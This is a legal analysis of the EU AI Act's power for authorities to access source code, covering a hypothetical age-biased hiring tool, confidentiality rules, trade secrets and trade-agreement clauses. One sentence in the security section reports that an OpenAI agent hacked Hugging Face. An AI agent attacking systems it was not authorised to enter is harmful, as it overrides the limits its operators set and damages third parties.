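The datasets do not explain the disparity between older and younger applicants. They contain plenty of older applicants, and equally qualified people in both groups have positive labels equally often. The documentation describes a filtering module that removes unsuitable applications, a learned model that rates the rest, and a scoring module that converts the ratings into final scores. The authority then tests the system by varying only the graduation year. A sudden drop in scores at one year would suggest a written rule, and a gradual decline would suggest a learned pattern. Neither would be conclusive, because programmers can write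 sliding scales and models can learn thresholds. In this case the results are too irregular to suggest either.

Nothing in Chapter III, Section 2 directly requires a system to treat groups equally, so the authority must choose carefully which requirement to rely on. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) links harmful model bias to Article 13(3)(b)(v), which covers what deployers must be told about performance for particular groups, and links faults in data to Article 10(2). Neither is a good basis here. The authority has already checked the data, and its tests already show that any assurance of equal treatment given to employers is wrong, so the provider could argue that the code is not needed to establish a breach of Article 13. Article 11 is a better basis because it requires documentation of the system's logic and main design choices, and the code can show whether the provider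 left a rule out of that documentation.

The request might read:

> The authority requests access under Article 74(13) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 to the source code of the filtering and scoring modules of the CV-screening tool, version 4.2, and to the configuration files they read. The authority needs this code to assess conformity with Article 11 and Annex IV, point 2(b), which require the provider to document the system's general logic and key design choices. The documentation mentions no rule that depends on age or dates. In April 2028 the authority submitted 2,000 applications from each of two equally qualified age groups. The pass rates were 30% and 21%, a gap of 9 percentage points with a margin of error of 2.7. The training, validation and testing data do not explain the gap. Further tests that varied only the graduation year did not establish whether a written rule or a learned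 pattern causes the gap, and the provider's written answers of 12 May do not identify a cause. The request does not cover the user interface, the training program or any other product. Two named inspectors will read the code at the provider's premises, subject to Article 78. The provider may comment within ten working days.

The provider's best reply is that the authority has already found that it made a false statement and can order a correction without seeing any code. That would be persuasive if the request rested on the false statement, but it is weaker against a request based on Article 11. An undocumented rule would be a separate infringement, and the authority cannot tell from pass rates whether one exists.

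Suppose the inspectors find a line in the scoring module that deducts five points from any applicant whose first degree is more than 25 years old. At the authority's request, the provider reruns all 4,000 applications without the deduction, and the pass rates are 30% and 29%. The remaining gap is within the margin of error, so the rule accounts for most or all of the difference. The documentation omitted a design choice that affects older applicants, and the authority can order the provider to remove the rule and correct the documentation. Under Article 11 of the Market Surveillance Regulation, authorities in other Member States can use the same evidence without further formalities, and they must presume that the tool is non-compliant unless their own investigation shows otherwise. If national law allows it, the authority can also recover the cost of its tests from the provider.

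In a different version of the case, the inspectors find no written rule about age in the filter or the scoring module. The filter removes only applicants without a required licence, and the scoring module turns every rating into a score in the same way. Between the two, a few lines of code pass the full text of each CV, including the graduation year, to a model built on another company's pre-trained language model. The gap arises in the model's weights, possibly from data that the start-up never held. The code cannot show how the model uses a graduation year. A printout of the weights would not show this either, because they are numbers and contain no written rule about age.

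The authority would learn more from experiments on the working model. It could ask the provider to rerun the applications with all dates removed. If the gap closed, the dates would be the likely cause. It could also ask the AI Office for information about the underlying model. Even if the cause is unknown, the authority can require the provider to correct the tool and the information it gives employers about the tool, because the 4,000 test applications show that older applicants do worse.

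## Trade secrets, security and trade agreements: the objections and the replies

Two industry associations want the legislature to delete Article 74(13), which gives authorities the power to access source code. In June 2025, DIGITALEUROPE argued that authorities lack the technical means and resources to keep the code safe. It warned that a leak could expose vulnerabilities and that someone with access could sell the code or pass it to competitors, so it wants only providers to handle it. It also argued that the power conflicts with the EU–Japan trade agreement. *AI Act Simplification*, by the German digital industry association Bitkom, makes the same case in almost the same words, but says only that the power "may conflict" with that agreement.

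Some earlier requests were milder. In *EU AI Act* (2023), the Polish employers' confederation Lewiatan asked for adequate protection of trade secrets and source code. *BSA Voices Concerns Over Source Code Access* (Newman, 2024) quoted the software group's warning that access would jeopardise trade secrets and require "a very high level of technical understanding".

The case for deletion is strong because nobody can make leaked code secret again. A court can annul an unlawful request and perhaps award damages, but competitors will still have the code. A provider that sells throughout the Union also has to trust every authority that might investigate it, and a single authority with weak security could leak the code.

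### What Article 78 requires of authorities

The confidentiality rules in *Article 78*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, cover everything an authority obtains under Article 74. They bind the Commission, market surveillance authorities, notified bodies and anyone else involved in applying the Act, including an outside programmer an authority hires to read code. All must protect trade secrets and intellectual property, expressly including source code. They must also protect inspections and audits, so confidentiality is not meant to obstruct an investigation.

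The authority's duties start when it makes a request, because it may ask only for data that are "strictly necessary" to assess the system's risk and exercise its powers. This requirement adds little to the two conditions for source code in Article 74(13). It gives a provider another argument for offering a sample of a dataset, because Article 74(12) says only "necessary".

Once it has the material, the authority must put "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures" in place. Article 78 does not require any particular measure, such as encryption or computers cut off from the internet. The authority must delete the data as soon as it no longer needs them. If a few lines of code prove an infringement, the authority presumably needs them until the last appeal is decided.

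Authorities can share confidential information with each other and with the Commission, but the recipient must consult the authority that supplied it before disclosing it further. The recipient does not need that authority's consent, and Article 78 gives the provider no right to be consulted. The Commission and Member States can also exchange confidential information with regulators outside the Union that have agreed to protect it. These rules do not prevent an authority from issuing warnings. For example, it can tell employers that a hiring tool discriminates without publishing the code.

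Stricter rules apply to biometric, law enforcement and migration systems. If police, immigration or asylum authorities develop such a system, the technical documentation stays on their premises. The market surveillance authority can demand immediate access or a copy, but only staff with the right security clearance may read it. If these bodies or border authorities use such a system, and disclosing shared information about it would endanger public and national security, the authority using it must also be consulted first. Authorities may not exchange sensitive operational data. The premises rule covers only documentation, and private companies have no equivalent.

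### Trade secrecy as a ground for refusal

BSA is right that source code is often a trade secret, but that does not entitle a provider to withhold it. The Trade Secrets Directive (Directive (EU) 2016/943) protects companies against people who acquire, use or disclose their secrets unlawfully. Under its Article 3(2), acquiring a secret is lawful where Union or national law requires or allows it. Its Article 1(2) preserves rules that oblige companies to disclose secrets to public authorities in the public interest, and Article 74(13) of the AI Act is such a rule. A provider that complies keeps its trade secret, because code shown to officials who must keep it confidential is still not generally known.

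The duty of confidentiality in Article 78 has an exception for the cases in Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive, which include journalism and exposing wrongdoing in the public interest. An inspector who revealed that a provider had hidden a discriminatory rule might therefore have a defence, although the AI Act does not specify how the exception applies to officials.

The Court of Justice rejected a blanket claim of secrecy in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. When the customer asked how the check worked, the credit agency invoked trade secrecy. The Court held that data protection law entitled the customer to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles used to reach the result. If the agency believed that this would reveal a trade secret,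 it had to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court to weigh both sides' interests. National law could not, as a rule, exclude access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

By analogy, a provider cannot block a request under Article 74(13) just by calling its code a trade secret. The argument for access may be stronger here, since the Court treated confidential disclosure to an authority as a way of protecting the secret. However, the data protection authority in that situation decides a dispute between a company and a customer, whereas a market surveillance authority decides whether its own request is justified. A provider can reasonably want a court to review that decision.

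Some critics think the Act already protects companies too much. Gauci, a Maltese lawyer, argues in *Secrecy Without Oversight* (2025) that Article 78 limits authorities to what is strictly necessary while letting companies claim secrecy with little proof. Gauci expects companies to redact documents and exaggerate what is secret, so that authorities have to litigate before they can inspect anything. The paper proposes a presumption in favour of disclosure and a 30-day limit for companies to substantiate secrecy claims. If a company missed the deadline, the authority would automatically get access in a secure environment.

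Gauci overstates what companies can do under Article 78. The article regulates how authorities request and handle information, but it does not give anyone a right to withhold it. Gauci's warning about delay is more convincing, because the Act has no separate procedure for resolving secrecy claims, and a dispute over a few redacted pages could take as long as a challenge to the whole request. A fixed deadline would prevent some delay without weakening the protection of genuine secrets.

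### Staff, expertise and security

DIGITALEUROPE and Bitkom cite no breach, audit or staffing figure to show that authorities cannot protect source code. Article 70 requires Member States to give their authorities adequate staff and infrastructure, including people who understand AI and cybersecurity, and to report on those resources every two years. But this duty does not prove that the staff exist. The Commission's unit for evaluating advanced models had 36 people in July 2026, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). That is only indirect evidence about inspections under Article 74, but it suggests that even the Commission has few specialists to spare. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, promises the AI Office "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the normal budget process.

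Stan also reported that, days earlier, an OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Keeping code with the provider therefore does not guarantee its safety either, but a second copy at an authority gives attackers another target.

An authority can avoid creating that target by reading the code on the provider's premises. The inspectors could use a computer with no internet connection, record which files they open and take away only the lines that prove an infringement. They could also keep a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the files that changes if anyone alters them, so that a court can later confirm which version they read. To check that this version is the one on sale, they could watch the provider build the program from the code and compare its output with the live system's.

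These precautions would remove most of the risk of theft from the authority, though an inspector could still remember and repeat what the code does. The Act does not require them, but a provider that offers proper access on its premises can argue that a full copy is not "strictly necessary" under Article 78. The security objection is therefore a good reason to make on-site reading the normal method, but a weaker reason to abolish access. Gauci instead proposes that authorities build their own secure facilities, funded by a levy on industry. Inspectors would have better tools there, but a successful attack could expose the code of many companies at once.

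BSA's point about expertise is partly right, because an inspector who does not understand a system may misread its code. But the task is easier when the inspector has a precise question. *Algorithms Off-limits?* (Irion, 2022) cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which American academics identified the offending section of the software. Authorities can also bring in specialists. The Omnibus lets the AI Office appoint independent experts and auditors and order companies to explain their systems. National authorities can call on the Act's scientific panel, though they may have to pay a fee.

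Every additional reader makes a leak more likely, and a consultant may later work for a competitor. Bertuzzi reported that the Commission's draft rules for inspecting general-purpose models contained independence criteria for experts, but Article 74 contains none for the consultants that national authorities hire. A provider has good reason to ask who will read its code and whom those people have worked for.

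### Source code clauses in trade agreements

DIGITALEUROPE's trade objection is based on the source code clause in trade agreements, which stops each government from requiring access to source code owned by the other side's companies. As Irion explains, such clauses are meant to counter forced technology transfer, where a country admits foreign companies only if they hand over valuable know-how. Nobody accuses the Union, Japan or the United Kingdom of this practice, but they include the clause in their agreements with each other to set a standard for negotiations with other countries.

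Most Favoured Nation's *Digital Trade Rulez* reproduces Article 207 of the EU–UK Trade and Cooperation Agreement. The article begins with a general ban on requiring access to source code, and a request to a British company under Article 74(13) plainly falls within it. The request is compatible with the agreement only if an exception applies. For the code of a British hiring tool, the result might be as follows:

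| Exception in the EU–UK agreement | Would it cover the request? |
|---|---|
| Requirement by a court or administrative tribunal | Probably, in Member States where the authority must obtain a court order; otherwise no |
| Requirement by a competition authority | No |
| Requirement by a regulator under laws on the public safety of users online, with safeguards against disclosure | Doubtful: Article 78 supplies the safeguards, but age discrimination in hiring is hardly a matter of public safety |
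| Enforcement of intellectual property rights | No |
| Measures under public procurement rules | No |
| General exceptions for public interest measures | Probably, if the Union can show that access is necessary |

The safety exception would fit a surgical robot badly, because the patient is not an online user, but it would fit some other products better, such as a chatbot that gives medical advice online.

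For most high-risk systems, the Union would therefore have to rely on the general exceptions. These permit measures necessary for certain public purposes, such as protecting health or enforcing laws otherwise compatible with the agreement, as long as the measures do not discriminate unfairly or serve as disguised protectionism. Britain could object that Article 207 mentions these exceptions only in connection with certification procedures, and an inspection after sale is not one. But that passage begins "For greater certainty", which normally introduces a clarification, not a limit on an existing exception.

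Article 74(13) is well suited to this defence. It applies to European and foreign providers alike, and an authority that meets its second condition has already shown that checking the data and documentation was not enough. A trade panel would look for a similar showing when deciding whether a less restrictive measure was available. Irion warns that the Union would bear the burden of proof and that the lack of international agreement on governing algorithms makes the outcome harder to predict.

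Article 8.73 of the EU–Japan agreement has narrower exceptions for regulators. It has none for online safety, and its exception for courts and competition authorities covers only remedies for violations of competition law. But it preserves the agreement's general and security exceptions, so the Union could make the same argument about necessity. DIGITALEUROPE says the agreement explicitly prohibits forced disclosure. That is true of the basic rule but leaves out those exceptions, so Bitkom's wording, "may conflict", is more accurate.

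A Japanese provider could not defeat a request by citing the clause in a European court, because the agreement does not give companies rights they can enforce there. Japan would have to start a dispute with the Union. The clause could still influence a court indirectly, since European courts try to interpret Union law consistently with international agreements. A judge might therefore apply the two conditions more strictly to Japanese-owned code.

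Even a proven conflict with the trade agreement would not justify deleting Article 74(13) for everyone. The agreement's clause protects only software owned by people or companies of the other party, so it does not apply to a request for a German start-up's own code. The Union could exempt Japanese-owned code, although European competitors would understandably object.

### Irion's case against the clauses

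Kristina Irion, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, thinks the clauses leave regulators too little freedom even with their exceptions. Her 2021 study for Germany's consumer organisations, *AI Regulation in the European Union and Trade Law*, concluded that they restrict the Union's ability to regulate AI.

The argument begins with the term "source code", which the agreements do not define but which ordinarily includes both hand-written algorithms and machine-generated code. A law that requires audits of such code therefore breaches the basic prohibition unless an exception applies. The specific exceptions mostly cover individual investigations and court cases, so Irion argues that a general duty to undergo independent audits would fall outside them. The general exceptions might permit such a duty, but a government could not know this in advance. Irion also considers the clauses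 unnecessary because copyright and trade secret law already protect code. The 2021 study recommended abandoning the clauses or limiting them to forced technology transfer, or alternatively adding an explicit exemption for algorithmic accountability.

Irion extends the argument to application programming interfaces, which are themselves written in source code. On that view, a law requiring companies to open an interface for testing would also breach the clause, which would threaten remote access to datasets under Article 74(12). This is less persuasive, because an inspector who queries an interface receives an answer without seeing the code that produced it. A requirement to redesign the interface or disclose how it works would raise a more serious problem.

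The reply that the exceptions are sufficient is strongest for Article 74(13), because the authority requests one system's code in one investigation and must keep it confidential. Irion accepts that the specific exceptions are meant for such case-by-case enforcement, but the Union's agreements do not make this clear for every field of regulation. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada is clearer because it lets a regulator require source code for a specific investigation, inspection or enforcement action, subject to safeguards against disclosure. An Article 74(13) request would easily fit that wording.

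Irion's criticism is stronger when applied to future rules. The Blavatnik School of Government's *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* (2024) points out that nobody yet knows what effective audits of complex AI will involve or how much developers will have to disclose. If regulators later need routine code audits before sale, the Union may already have promised its trading partners not to require them.

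### How trade officials narrowed the 2021 draft

A trade agreement has already influenced the AI Act. Irion obtained internal Commission documents through a freedom of information request, and Euractiv reported on them in *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI’s source codes*. Most Favoured Nation quotes the report's account of a note that the Commission's trade department wrote on 9 April 2021, shortly before the Commission published its proposal. To bring the draft into line with the EU–UK agreement, the trade officials asked their colleagues in digital policy to:

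- remove the word "full" from market surveillance authorities' access to source code;
- remove it from notified bodies' access too, and allow that access only for assessing the conformity of a high-risk system;
- bind both to confidentiality when they receive source code.

The published proposal contained all these changes. The first remains in the final Act, which gives authorities "full access" to documentation and datasets but only "access" to source code. Authorities probably lose little in practice, because they would have had to show that they needed the code anyway. However, they can no longer argue from the wording that one justified request entitles them to the entire codebase.

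The episode supports Irion's claim that source code clauses restrict regulation, since this clause changed a law before any trading partner had complained. It also weakens DIGITALEUROPE's case for deleting the power, because the trade officials compared the power with the Union's commitments to Britain and asked only for narrower wording. The Council later narrowed it again by adding the second condition.

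In April 2023, a non-governmental organisation asked the Commission for its trade department's papers on the Act dating from April 2021 onwards. According to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give full public access*, the Commission identified 14 documents that August but withheld two completely and parts of two others, mainly to protect its position in trade negotiations. It granted wider access in September 2024, after the Act had become law, which was too late for anyone who wanted to challenge the influence of trade policy on the legislation.

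### The agreements with Singapore and India

The Union has continued to include source code clauses in its trade agreements. It concluded a digital trade agreement with Singapore in July 2024. EDRi (2025), a network of digital rights groups, criticised the clauses in this agreement and the one with South Korea as barriers to software oversight, but acknowledged that the exceptions allow some access in theory.

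The text of the Union's trade agreement with India followed in February 2026. Tech Policy Press' *How India's New Free Trade Agreement With the EU Limits AI Governance* criticises its broad ban and narrow, "largely reactive" exceptions, which could prevent Indian regulators from auditing algorithms before a problem arises. That criticism applies less to Article 74(13), because authorities use it to investigate a particular system.

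In a May 2026 resolution, the European Parliament called for trade agreements to "preserve the technical access needed by regulators to enforce the AI Act", according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on Commission to assess impact of trade agreements*. The resolution does not bind the Commission's negotiators, but they could meet Parliament's request by adding an exception for regulators who need source code in a specific investigation, as the United States, Mexico and Canada did in 2018.
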